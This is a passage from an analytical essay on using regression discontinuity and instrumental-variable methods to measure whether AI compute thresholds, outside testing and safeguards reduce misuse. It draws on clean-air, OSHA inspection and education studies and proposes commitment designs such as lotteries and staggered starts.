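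or a fall of 15 percentage points. Crossing the threshold changed the testing of only 40 per cent of models, so their misuse rate must have fallen by 15 points on average to bring the overall rate down by 6. These invented groups would produce the result:

| Models near the threshold | Share of models | Successful misuse, just below | Successful misuse, just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test them either way | 30% | 25% | 25% |
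| Outsiders test them only above the threshold | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Outsiders never test them | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 24% |

The estimate is the effect of testing on the second group, which statisticians call the compliers. It doesn't measure the effect for developers who would hire testers anyway or for those who never would. The researcher also can't tell which models are compliers, because a tested model above the threshold might have been tested anyway.

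Comparing tested and untested models below the threshold would give a difference of only 7 points. The tested models in that group all come from developers who volunteered, and their models might have been unusually safe or unusually dangerous without the tests.

### Four conditions

The ratio equals the effect of testing only if four conditions set out by Sawarni and colleagues hold. The first is relevance: crossing the threshold must change the share of models that outsiders test. If outsiders test 78 per cent of models just below the threshold and 80 per cent just above it, a researcher can learn almost nothing about the effect of testing from the threshold.

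Independence requires that whether a model falls above or below the threshold be unrelated to how it would have fared with or without testing, and to whether its developer would have hired testers. This assumption fails if careful developers shrink their training runs to stay below the threshold. Testing then looks less useful than it is.

Exclusion requires crossing the threshold to affect misuse only through outside testing. AI thresholds are most likely to fail this condition, because they usually bring several duties at once. Suppose the other duties account for 2 of the 6 points. The true effect of testing is then −0.04 / 0.40, or −10 points, and the original estimate of −15 is half as large again. In general,

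estimate = true effect + (direct effect of crossing / change in share tested)

Dividing by the increase in the share tested magnifies the error. A direct effect of 2 points adds 5 points to the estimate here, and would add 20 if crossing the threshold raised the share tested by only 10 points.

Developers who hire outside testers for every model offer a useful check on exclusion, though no test can prove that it holds. Crossing the threshold doesn't change their testing, so their misuse rate shouldn't jump if exclusion holds. If it falls by 2 points, the other duties are the likely reason, and the researcher could subtract those 2 points from the overall fall of 6, assuming the other duties work equally well at other developers. Without such a group, the researcher can still show how the estimate depends on the assumed effect of the other duties. If those duties lower misuse by 0, 2, 4 or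 6 points, the results would imply that testing lowers it by 15, 10, 5 or 0 points, respectively.

The last condition, monotonicity, is that crossing the threshold must not make any developer give up outside testing. A small company might do so if it has to spend its testing budget on compliance paperwork. Suppose crossing leads developers to start testing 45 per cent of models and stop testing 5 per cent, and that testing lowers misuse by 10 points for the first group and 30 for the second. The share tested rises by 40 points, but misuse falls by only 0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 3 points. The estimated effect of testing is then a reduction of 3 / 0.40 = 7.5 points, which is smaller than the effect on either group.

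### Clean air and house prices

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties where air pollution exceeds a federal ceiling are in "nonattainment", and their polluters face stricter rules. *Does air quality matter?* (Chay and Greenstone, 2005) used this status as an instrument to estimate how much cleaner air adds to house prices. Directly comparing pollution levels with house prices was unreliable and sometimes implied that dirtier air made houses more valuable, perhaps because busy, prosperous places also tend to be polluted.

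The treatment here is an amount of pollution, so the ratio is the percentage change in house prices divided by the percentage change in airborne particles. If nonattainment lowered particles by 10 per cent and raised prices by 2.5 per cent, the ratio would be −0.25. Chay and Greenstone estimate ratios from −0.20 to −0.35, and they link the cleaner air that followed the mid-1970s designations to a $45 billion increase in housing values in nonattainment counties.

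Exclusion is doubtful here because the rules also burdened local factories. Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, cite an earlier estimate that nonattainment counties lost 592,000 manufacturing jobs relative to other counties between 1972 and 1987. Job losses should lower house prices, so Chay and Greenstone's figures probably understate the value of clean air. The other duties that apply at an AI threshold are more likely to reduce misuse, which would make outside testing look more effective than it is.

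Cropper and colleagues also question whether researchers have used the right instrument. Before 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency assigned nonattainment status to whole regions, but Chay and Greenstone and others inferred each county's status from its own pollution monitors. In 1972 the agency put 2,069 counties in nonattainment for particles, including many below the ceiling. Cropper and colleagues found no reliable evidence that these official designations reduced pollution by 1976. When they inferred status from the monitors, they found an effect, apparently because regulators concentrated on the dirtiest counties.

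The same could happen with AI. If the European Commission pursues only some of the models above 10²⁵ FLOP, its attention may change developers' behaviour more than a model's legal status does. A researcher should check which of the two affects testing before choosing an instrument. Attention would be the riskier instrument, because the Commission may well pursue the models it considers most dangerous.

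Sager and Singer (2023), in *Clean Identification?*, applied the instrument to 2005 rules on finer particles. They found that an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison overstated the effect of nonattainment on pollution about threefold, because dirtier places were already cleaning up faster than others. The estimated value of clean air is a ratio that divides by the fall in pollution, so the overstatement made clean air look less valuable than it was. Their preferred correction changed the ratio from about −0.8 to −1.4.

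### Workplace inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began using injury rates to choose workplaces for inspection in 1999. The main running variable was the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers that caused someone to miss work, have restricted duties or change jobs. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) used the cutoff for OSHA's main inspection list as an instrument. For most industries the cutoff was 15 in the 2002 data, which OSHA used to plan inspections from April 2004 to August 2005. Li and Singleton then looked at injuries in 2006.

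Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by 22.7 percentage points. OSHA didn't have enough inspectors to visit every workplace on the list, so the design was fuzzy. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection reduced cases by 1.79 per 100 workers in the following calendar year, or about 20 per cent.

There are several reasons to believe that crossing the cutoff affected injuries only through inspections. OSHA also sent warning letters to workplaces with high injury rates, but the cutoff for letters was much lower, so workplaces on both sides of the inspection cutoff got them. Inspections that followed accidents or complaints didn't jump at the cutoff. Neither inspections nor injuries jumped in states that supplied the same data but didn't take part in the programme, or in the 1996 data, which OSHA never used to choose workplaces. Independence is also plausible, because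 employers reported their injuries before OSHA set each year's cutoffs.

AI compute thresholds, which developers know years ahead and which bring several duties at once, lack these advantages.

Even the OSHA cutoff can't isolate the effect of every part of an inspection, because crossing it also raised the chance of a fine by 15.4 percentage points. Only if inspections without fines had no effect on injuries could a researcher divide the same fall in injuries by 0.154 and conclude that a fine prevents 2.6 cases per 100 workers.

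Incomplete records are another problem because they can make the estimated effect too large. Li and Singleton estimate that they could match only about 83 per cent of inspections to the right workplace. If they missed the rest, the true jump in inspections was larger and the effect of each inspection up to 17 per cent smaller. Outside tests of AI models are probably harder to trace, since developers don't have to announce them. If a researcher learns of only 80 per cent of tests, a 40-point jump in testing looks like 32 points, and the estimated effect of testing rises from 15 points to almost 19.

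The inspection result is less reliable than the design behind it. In the published version, Li and Singleton (2019) report no effect on other injury rates or in later years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an OSHA programme that assigned some inspections at random, and found 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over the next five years. This is good evidence that inspections prevent injuries, but the size and duration of the effect at a given workplace remain uncertain.

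### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it changes the treatment only slightly compared with the uncertainty in measuring that change. Two of OSHA's other cutoffs illustrate this problem. The cutoff for its secondary list was lower than the one for its main list, and the cutoff for warning letters was lower still. Li and Singleton report small increases in inspections at both, but no measurable change in injuries. The last column below shows the result of using each cutoff as an instrument for inspections.

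| Cutoff | Jump in chance of inspection (points) | Jump in cases per 100 workers | Implied effect of an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main list | 22.7 | −0.41 | −1.8 |
| Secondary list | 3.8 | +0.07 | +2.0 |
| Warning letter | 1.5 | +0.20 | +13.7 |

The estimate that an inspection causes almost 14 extra injuries per 100 workers is not credible. The jump of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.12, so it could easily be due to chance even with well over 100,000 observations, and dividing it by 0.0147 multiplies it by 68. The letter itself might also have changed how employers behaved or reported injuries, which would violate the exclusion restriction, and the division would magnify that error too.

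Researchers usually measure an instrument's strength with the first-stage F-statistic. For a single threshold it is

F = (jump in treatment / standard error of the jump)²

A common rule of thumb is that the first-stage F-statistic should be at least 10. With the 60 evenly spread models from the earlier RD example, the standard error of a jump from 30 to 70 per cent in outside testing is about 24 percentage points. F is then (40 / 24)², or about 2.8, even though a 40-point jump is large. Reaching 10 would take about 210 models.

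With so few models, the measured jump in testing could easily be 10 points or 80. Dividing a 6-point fall in misuse by these jumps gives estimated effects of −60 and −7.5 points. The measured jump could even be slightly negative, in which case testing would appear to increase misuse.

The usual 95 per cent interval is unreliable when an instrument is weak. A better method is to check whether the data are compatible with each possible effect. For example, if testing lowers misuse by 15 points and the share tested jumps by 0.4 at the threshold, misuse should fall by 6 points there. The resulting interval contains every effect compatible with the data, allowing for the uncertainty in both jumps. With 60 models whose misuse rates typically differ by 8 points, the interval would include zero and have no lower limit, so the study couldn't rule out that testing does nothing or that it prevents nearly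 all misuse.

Sager and Singer had a similar problem near the clean-air cutoff. In one of their estimates, particles there fell by 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre, with a standard error of 0.40, so F was practically zero. When they let the effect of nonattainment vary with how polluted a place had been and whether an earlier rule already covered it, F rose to 55 in the corresponding house-price analysis.

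An AI researcher could similarly split the data by developer size, because a threshold might greatly increase testing among small developers and hardly change it among large ones, who often hire testers anyway. But every extra split creates another instrument, and using many weak instruments together pulls the estimate towards the plain comparison of tested and untested models. With 60 models, I would split the data once at most, and choose the split before seeing the results.

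### Other candidate instruments

The availability of evaluators might also change which models outsiders test, and it is the most promising alternative to a threshold. Few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, so a developer may go without an outside test simply because every suitable team is busy in the weeks before release.

This fails if evaluators prioritize the most dangerous models, or if careful developers book months ahead. A developer might also postpone the release until an evaluation team is free and use the extra time to fix problems, so availability would affect misuse through the delay as well as the test.

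A lottery would remove the problem of priority. OSHA's local offices sometimes had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on their lists, so they worked out how many they could visit and chose that many at random. Suppose 60 developers each submit a model for 30 testing slots, and outsiders test 90 per cent of the models that win a slot and 10 per cent of the others. The first-stage F-statistic would be above 100, and the study could reliably detect an effect of about 7 percentage points.

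Researchers could also use the choice of evaluator as an instrument for a safeguard adopted after testing. Suppose one team recommends the safeguard for 60 per cent of the models it tests and another for 40 per cent, and which team is available for a given model is down to chance. Monotonicity is doubtful, though, because the first team may be stricter about biological weapons and the second about cyberattacks. Some models would then get the safeguard only if the team that is more lenient overall tested them. Exclusion fails if one team also gives developers better advice.

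Chip supply is a much worse instrument, although shortages and export controls are largely outside a developer's control. A shortage can keep a model below a compute threshold and so make outside testing less likely, but it also makes the model less capable, which affects misuse directly. Suppose a shortage halves training compute and lowers the share of models tested by 20 points. If testing a model lowers its misuse rate by 15 points, the drop in testing raises the average misuse rate by 3 points. If the misuse rate also rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, halving compute lowers it by about 3 points. These effects cancel out, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that testing has no effect. Chip supply might still work as an instrument for the effect of compute itself.

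Differences between jurisdictions may not change testing at all if developers sell the same model everywhere. Where testing does differ, privacy law, liability, customers and developers also differ, and any of these could affect misuse.

Comparing jurisdictions is more useful for checking a threshold study, as Li and Singleton did with the states outside OSHA's programme. The EU's duties don't apply to models that nobody offers in Europe, so outside testing and misuse shouldn't jump at 10²⁵ FLOP among those models. If misuse also falls at the threshold among them, something other than the EU's rules is probably responsible. There may be too few such models for a precise check, but a large jump would still suggest a problem with the study.

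## What an estimate at the cutoff says about other models and developers

A regression discontinuity measures a safeguard's effect on models at the cutoff. For the EU's systemic-risk rules, these are models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, which are mid-range by late 2026. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, used about 50 times as much. People worry most about the strongest models, and the rules' effect on those might be larger, because a stronger model has more dangerous knowledge for a filter to block, or smaller, because its developer is more likely to have had a good filter already.

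*Wanna Get Away?* (Angrist and Rokkanen, 2015) describes the same problem at Boston's selective public schools. Most students who barely got in gained little in test scores. But they may have been the least able to use an advanced curriculum, so the result might not apply to students who qualified easily.

### What 10²⁵ FLOP buys

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can easily measure. Regulators care about capability, but compute is easier to measure. Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

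Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, which is 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average estimate of k is 0.168, and b is estimated to have risen by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

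Sixfold progress each year compounds to 216-fold over three years. If that pace held from late 2023 to late 2026, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would be as capable as one trained with 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP using 2023 methods. A capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would now take about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the 10²³ FLOP threshold at which the European Commission presumes a model is general-purpose.

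Other estimates differ a lot. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites figures from threefold to 60-fold a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | 2023 compute that matches 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Lowest figure in *The Closing Window* | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, leading models | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 7.3 × 10²⁷ |
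| 60-fold | Highest figure in *The Closing Window* | 2.2 × 10³⁰ |

The sixfold figure depends on three families of Llama models, which separately imply gains of about 4-, 5- and 20-fold. The highest estimate, from the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, looks less reliable. A commenter objects that it depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. All the equivalents in the table are extrapolations, since nobody had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 2023. Ho and colleagues had too little data to check whether progress is equally fast at every scale.

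Their capability score avoids some of this extrapolation. It rises by about 0.3 a year when compute is held fixed, so three years of better algorithms raise it by about 85 per cent of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the same data, the best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year. Models at 10²⁵ FLOP are therefore getting more capable while falling further behind the leaders, and an estimate from 2026 will soon apply to neither the models at the threshold nor the strongest ones.

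The drift continues after training, since Ansari notes that extra computation during use can give even a model below 10²⁵ FLOP frontier-level capability.

Changing the unit wouldn't stop the drift. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million, which buys more operations as chips get cheaper. Kaplan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Such a limit would account for better pretraining algorithms but not for gains from later training.

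### Pooling models from different years

Because so few models are near the threshold, a researcher will want to combine data from several years. On the base-10 logarithmic scale, a year of sixfold algorithmic progress equals 0.78, nearly the bandwidth of 1 in the earlier examples. If the share of harmful answers rises by 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, then a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will have a share 7.8 points higher than a model trained with the same compute a year earlier. This difference is larger than the 6-point effect the study is designed to detect.

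The difference between years needn't bias the estimate if models just above and just below the cutoff have the same mix of release dates. It still makes the estimate less precise, and with releases spread evenly over two years, the standard error rises by about 15 per cent unless the researcher adjusts for release date.

Adjusting for the date doesn't help if the safeguard's effect itself changes. Suppose it lowers harmful answers by 2, 6 and 10 points in three successive years, with 10, 20 and 30 models near the cutoff. The pooled estimate would be about −7.3 points, which is wrong for all three years and probably understates the effect in the next. Estimating each year separately would show the trend, but an estimate based on a third of the models has a standard error about 1.7 times as large.

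### Using the slope of the effect

Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, show that the data at a cutoff also reveal whether the effect is growing or shrinking there. The slope of the effect is the slope of the line just above the cutoff minus the slope just below it. In the earlier example with ten models, harmful answers rose by 11.5 points per tenfold increase in compute above the line and by 9.0 points below it. The safeguard therefore prevented 2.5 points less for each tenfold increase:

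effect at x = −6.3 + 2.5x

| Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | −6.3 | −10.1 to −2.5 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | −5.5 | −9.8 to −1.3 |
| 10²⁶ | −3.8 | −10.7 to 3.1 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | −2.1 | −12.6 to 8.5 |

At Grok 4's size, the safeguard could be anywhere from seriously harmful to twice as effective as it is at the cutoff. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if both lines stay straight well beyond the data. The slope is more useful for judging how far to trust the original estimate than for predicting the effect on the largest models.

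Dong and Lewbel applied the method to a Massachusetts scholarship that waived tuition at the state's public colleges for students with high test scores. At the cutoff, the offer led 7.6 per cent of recipients to choose a four-year public college over a private one. The effect fell quickly as scores rose, probably because stronger students could get into much better private colleges. The effect of AI rules may also shrink as developers get larger, if the largest would have adopted most of the safeguards anyway.

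The slope can also help a regulator considering a small change to the threshold. Lowering it to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would give an effect of about −7.1 points for models at the new threshold. This estimate assumes what the paper calls local policy invariance, meaning that moving the threshold doesn't itself change the effect on a model of a given size. Merit awards could violate this assumption if a lower pass mark created so many winners that the award lost prestige. An AI threshold could violate it if covering more models left criminals with fewer unprotected ones, and they tried harder to break the safeguards as a result.

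### Using other information about each model

Angrist and Rokkanen extrapolated from fitted curves in Boston, but the results were mostly imprecise and depended on the curve they chose. They had more success using students' earlier test scores and demographic details, which largely explained why applicants to ninth grade with a higher admissions rank did better later. After accounting for these factors, they could compare admitted and rejected students far from the cutoff. The estimated effects there were similar to those at the cutoff.

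For AI, the equivalent would be to compare models with the same general capability and the same type of developer but different amounts of compute. Uneven algorithmic progress produces such pairs. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times as much as Qwen2.5 72B, which is below the EU's threshold. Yet Epoch AI gives them similar scores on its capability index, 127.7 and 129.3, with wide margins of error.

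Both models came out in 2024, before the EU's duties began, so they can't show what the duties do. They can help test the method's assumption that compute doesn't predict harmful answers once the researcher accounts for the other characteristics. If many such pairs gave clearly different rates of harmful answers before the duties began, the comparison would be unfair afterwards too.

The researcher must also choose characteristics that the safeguard doesn't change. If a developer removes dangerous biology from its training data, the model would score lower on a biology benchmark, and using that score as a measure of capability would hide part of the safeguard's benefit. The method also can't estimate the effect on the strongest models unless some untreated models are equally capable, and few models below 10²⁵ FLOP are likely to be. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP looks more suitable because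 some frontier Claude models used less compute than that, although duties that cover the whole developer may apply to those models anyway.

### Using several cutoffs

When different groups face different cutoffs, one group can show what would have happened to the other without treatment. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to study a student loan programme in Colombia. The government ranked students from 1 (best) to 1,000. Until 2008, students ranked 850 or better were eligible for a loan, while a later group had to rank 571 or better. A student ranked 650 was eligible in the earlier group but not in the later one.

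At rank 650, 75.6 per cent of the earlier group went on to higher education, compared with 70.6 per cent of the later group. But the groups differed in other ways. At rank 850, without loans, the earlier group's rate was 14.2 points lower. Assuming that this gap would have been the same at rank 650,

effect at rank 650 = 75.6 − (70.6 − 14.2) ≈ 19 percentage points

The effect at the 850 cutoff was only 13.7 points, so the programme seems to have helped stronger students more, though the intervals overlap. The key assumption is that the two groups' outcomes would run parallel without the programme. The researchers checked this among students below both cutoffs and found no sign of a difference in slope.

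Pooling data from several cutoffs can also give an estimate outside the range of the separate ones. Their estimates at the two cutoffs were 13.7 and 16.9 points, but pooling all the students gave 12.5. Cattaneo and colleagues explain that a pooled estimate is a weighted average of the separate effects in large samples but not necessarily in small ones.

### Could 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ work together?

The jumps at the EU's and California's cutoffs can't simply be averaged, because the duties differ. The cutoffs are also cumulative for most large models, which *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) distinguishes from the case where separate groups have separate cutoffs. Most models that cross California's cutoff of 10²⁶ are already subject to the EU's rules. A smaller jump there could therefore mean that safeguards work less well on bigger models, or just that California's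 rules add little to the EU's.

The Colombian method is more promising. It requires a comparison group of models that developers offer in California but not in Europe. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, these models face no duties under either law. Suppose that just below 10²⁵ FLOP, models sold in Europe give harmful answers 30 per cent of the time and the comparison models 32 per cent. At 5 × 10²⁵, the rates are 25 and 33 per cent. The estimated effect of the EU's duties at 5 × 10²⁵ is then 25 − (33 − 2) = −6 percentage points, where 2 is the gap between the groups just below 10²⁵.

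This calculation uses no models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so California's different duties don't affect it. The researcher would only need to leave out developers that already have a model above that threshold, because some of California's duties cover the whole company.

Finding enough comparison models would be much harder. Most large developers sell in Europe, and Cattaneo and colleagues call 1,000 observations a small sample in their simulations. Developers that stay out of Europe may do so because they don't want to meet its safety rules. The gap between them and the developers that sell there could then widen as models get larger, which would make the duties look better than they are. Even if the method worked, it would give estimates only up to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

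### When safeguards affect other models

All these methods assume that a safeguard on one model leaves other models unchanged. AI developers hire from one another, compete for the same customers and attract the same criminals, so this assumption is unlikely to hold.

In the invented example below, the models just above the line and the models just below it each have a million users. Without the rule, each group would have 20 misuse incidents a year. The rule requires a safeguard above the line that prevents six of that group's incidents.

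| What happens below the line | Incidents below | Incidents above | Estimated effect | Change in total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 14 | −6 | −6 |
| Developers extend the safeguard to half the models | 17 | 14 | −3 | −9 |
| Rivals copy the safeguard on every model | 14 | 14 | 0 | −12 |
| Rivals cut corners to speed up | 22 | 14 | −8 | −4 |
| Four of the six prevented incidents move there | 24 | 14 | −10 | −2 |

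The estimate understates a rule's overall benefit when safeguards spread to other models or developers, and overstates it when harm spreads to them. In this example, the rule that does the most good overall has an estimated effect of zero, and the rule that does the least good has the largest estimated effect.

Safeguards probably spread most easily within a company. If a researcher knows which smaller models have the safeguard, a fuzzy RD can recover its effect on a single model. In the second row, that estimate is −3 / 0.5 = −6, but it leaves out the three incidents prevented below the cutoff.

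Anthropic's policy makes some of its safeguards depend on what its competitors do. Under the heading "General upleveling", Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost. This effort need not include delaying a release. If all the competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their standard and to delay its own models until it does.

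Amodei also expects Anthropic to influence other companies, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

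Anthropic also expects harmful spillovers. It explains in the policy's introduction that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that this hasn't happened yet. Amodei concedes that being ahead makes it easier to influence other companies but also accelerates the whole field.

These statements show that a leading developer takes spillovers seriously, but they don't measure the spillovers. Anthropic also has a stake in both arguments, since one supports its decision to build frontier models and the other supports its decision to drop stricter unilateral promises.

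The bias depends on how close the affected rivals are to the cutoff. If a covered developer's delay leads rivals just below the cutoff to take less care over safety, the estimate is too large. If the rivals who speed up are all far above the cutoff, the models near it may not change at all. The estimate would then be correct for those models but leave out the added danger from models far above the cutoff.

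*Regression Discontinuity Designs Under Interference* (2024) shows that an ordinary RD can still identify the direct effect of treatment in such cases, given how everyone else has responded. In the last row of the table, covering one more model would cut that model's own incidents from 24 to 14, so −10 is the correct direct effect, but it is a very poor estimate of how many incidents the rule prevents.

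*Regression Discontinuity Design with Spillovers* (2024) studies spillovers between cases with similar values of the running variable. The effect that RD estimates then depends on how far the spillovers reach compared with the bandwidth. If they reach much further, models just above and just below the cutoff receive nearly the same spillover, and it cancels out of the comparison. If they reach only the nearest models, the estimated jump may include them. AI models that affect one another, though, are more likely to share a developer or customers than to have similar amounts of compute.

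Testing every model with the same dangerous requests removes one of these problems. The results don't depend on which models real criminals use, so misuse that moves from one model to another can't inflate the estimate. But the test can't detect that movement, so a researcher who wants to know the rule's total effect also needs incident counts for models well below the cutoff.

Changes over time among untreated models may also help show whether the rule affected them. In the earlier comparison of the jump at 10²⁵ FLOP before and after August 2025, harmful answers also fell by 2 points just below the line. The researcher subtracted this fall as a general trend, but if those developers had copied safeguards from larger models, it was a benefit of the rule. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could check whether the fall was greater at developers that also had a model above the line,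 and whether it began only after the larger model got its safeguards.

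## Writing commitments so that their effects can be measured

Many of these problems come from the wording of the commitments, and developers and lawmakers could fix some of them cheaply. Take a typical promise to apply stronger safeguards if evaluations suggest that a model has dangerous knowledge of biology. A researcher can do almost nothing with it. An invented version that could be studied might read:

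> Before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, we will give it one attempt at each of 400 biology tasks, drawn at random from 2,000 that an outside organisation keeps secret. If it solves 45 per cent or more, we will apply filter F within 14 days. For every model, including those that score below 45 per cent, we will record the score, its standard error and what we did, and let an outside tester examine the model.

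### Cheap changes first

Publishing the running variable is the easiest step, because the developer already has the number. Its error matters as much as the number itself. Outsiders' estimates are typically off by a factor of two, which gives a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a 37 per cent chance of appearing above the EU's threshold. A typical error of 10 per cent would cut that chance to about 1 per cent.

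Fixing the cutoff and the response beforehand costs no money, but it takes away the developer's discretion. The developer should also log what its staff did, because a release committee could ignore a tripwire. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem in a pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending employment programmes to jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored its advice.

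A fixed cutoff can become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value. Researchers can still measure the threshold's effects if policymakers keep each version for a stated period, such as a year, and record both the old and the new metric for every model released around the change.

Near misses are easy to record, but they are easily forgotten because a company has good reason to announce that a model crossed a threshold and none to announce that one fell two points short. The record of near misses should include models the company never released.

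Registering the analysis in advance takes a few days' work. The analyst files a dated plan that names the main outcome, the bandwidth and how overrides will be treated. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration vary widely, which shows how much an analyst's choices can matter.

Separating duties that now start together is harder, because lawmakers have to cover more models or delay a duty. The most useful change would be to start incident reporting at a lower threshold than the other duties. If EU providers had to report serious incidents from 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and to evaluate and secure their models from 10²⁵ FLOP, models just above and just below 10²⁵ would face the same reporting rules. A fall in recorded incidents at 10²⁵ would then be much more likely to reflect a fall in real ones.

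Measuring outcomes on both sides of the threshold probably costs the most, since someone has to test models that no rule covers. If testing cost $50,000 a model, an invented figure, testing 60 models would cost $3 million, half of it for models below the threshold. Developers have little reason to pay for that half. Public money seems more appropriate, and the California report calls for "evidence-generating policy".

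### Staggered starts and surprise reviews

If every developer must adopt a safeguard on the same day, there is no group without it to compare them with. A regulator could instead draw lots so that half the developers start in January and half in July. All of them end up with the safeguard, and for six months the late starters show what would have happened without it.

With a staggered start, the standard error in the earlier example of 60 models from 12 developers would be about 0.45 standard deviations of the outcome, half that of an RD study with the same models. That is a large improvement, but the sample is still small, and the smallest reliably detectable effect is about 1.3 standard deviations. Late starters may also prepare early, which would make the safeguard look less effective than it is.

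Random timing also helps with reviews, because a company that knows the date can prepare for it. If reviewers randomly pick exactly one week in each quarter, the company can relax after the review until the next quarter. A separate draw every week, with a 1 in 13 chance of a review, gives the same number of reviews on average and keeps the chance of a review constant from week to week.

### A lottery around the cutoff

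In a tie-breaker design, a rule covers every case far above the cutoff and none far below it, and a lottery decides the cases in between. In *Optimizing the Tie-Breaker Regression Discontinuity Design* (2020), Art Owen and Hal Varian worked out how much precision the lottery adds. They had in mind scholarships and customer loyalty schemes, where an organisation wants to reward the people at the top of its list and find out whether the rewards work.

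An ordinary RD is imprecise because compute and treatment are so closely related that the data can barely separate their effects. A lottery weakens the relationship. If models are evenly spread across the window and the researcher fits one line to the treated models and another to the untreated ones,

variance of the estimate / variance in a randomised trial = 1 / (1 − r²), where r = 0.87 × (1 − d²)

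Here r is the correlation between compute and treatment, and d is the share of the window that the lottery covers. With no lottery, r² is 0.75 and the variance is four times that of a randomised trial, as in the earlier calculation for 60 models. The table applies the formula to those models, which lie between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Lottery band (FLOP) | Models in the lottery | r | Standard error | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
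|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RD) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ | 18 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 30 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| 2 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ | 42 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Whole window | 60 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.7 |

A lottery for half of the models cuts the standard error by a third. An ordinary regression discontinuity design would need about 140 models to match that precision.

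The lottery also makes the result more credible, because a researcher can compare winners and losers within the band without assuming a linear trend. With 30 models, the standard error is still only about 0.37. The lottery makes avoidance less attractive too. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to escape the rule now has a 50% chance of being subject to it, and would have to stay below 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to be sure of escaping.

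Owen and Varian weigh this precision against what the organisation loses by not applying the safeguard to every model above the line. In the 30-model lottery, seven or eight models above the line lose the safeguard and about as many below it gain one. If the share of harmful answers the safeguard prevents rises by 2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, the swap causes a net loss of about 1 percentage point of prevention for each of those seven or eight models. The loss is small because models near a threshold are so similar, which is also why the exact position of a threshold is usually hard to defend.

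### California's random inspections

Regulators have used lotteries before, sometimes without meaning to run an experiment. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from lists of employers in hazardous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not drawn.

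Inspected workplaces later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries (95 per cent interval about 2 to 16 per cent). The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (interval about 8 to 40 per cent), and the researchers estimated the average saving at roughly $355,000 per workplace. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors check employers' own injury logs, which may lead employers to record more injuries.

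Few studies of safety regulation are this convincing, and the agency only had to choose which workplaces to inspect at random and keep the lists. But even with 818 workplaces, the data were consistent with anything from a trivial to a large effect on injuries. An AI regulator will have far fewer frontier developers to inspect, so its estimates would probably be even less precise.

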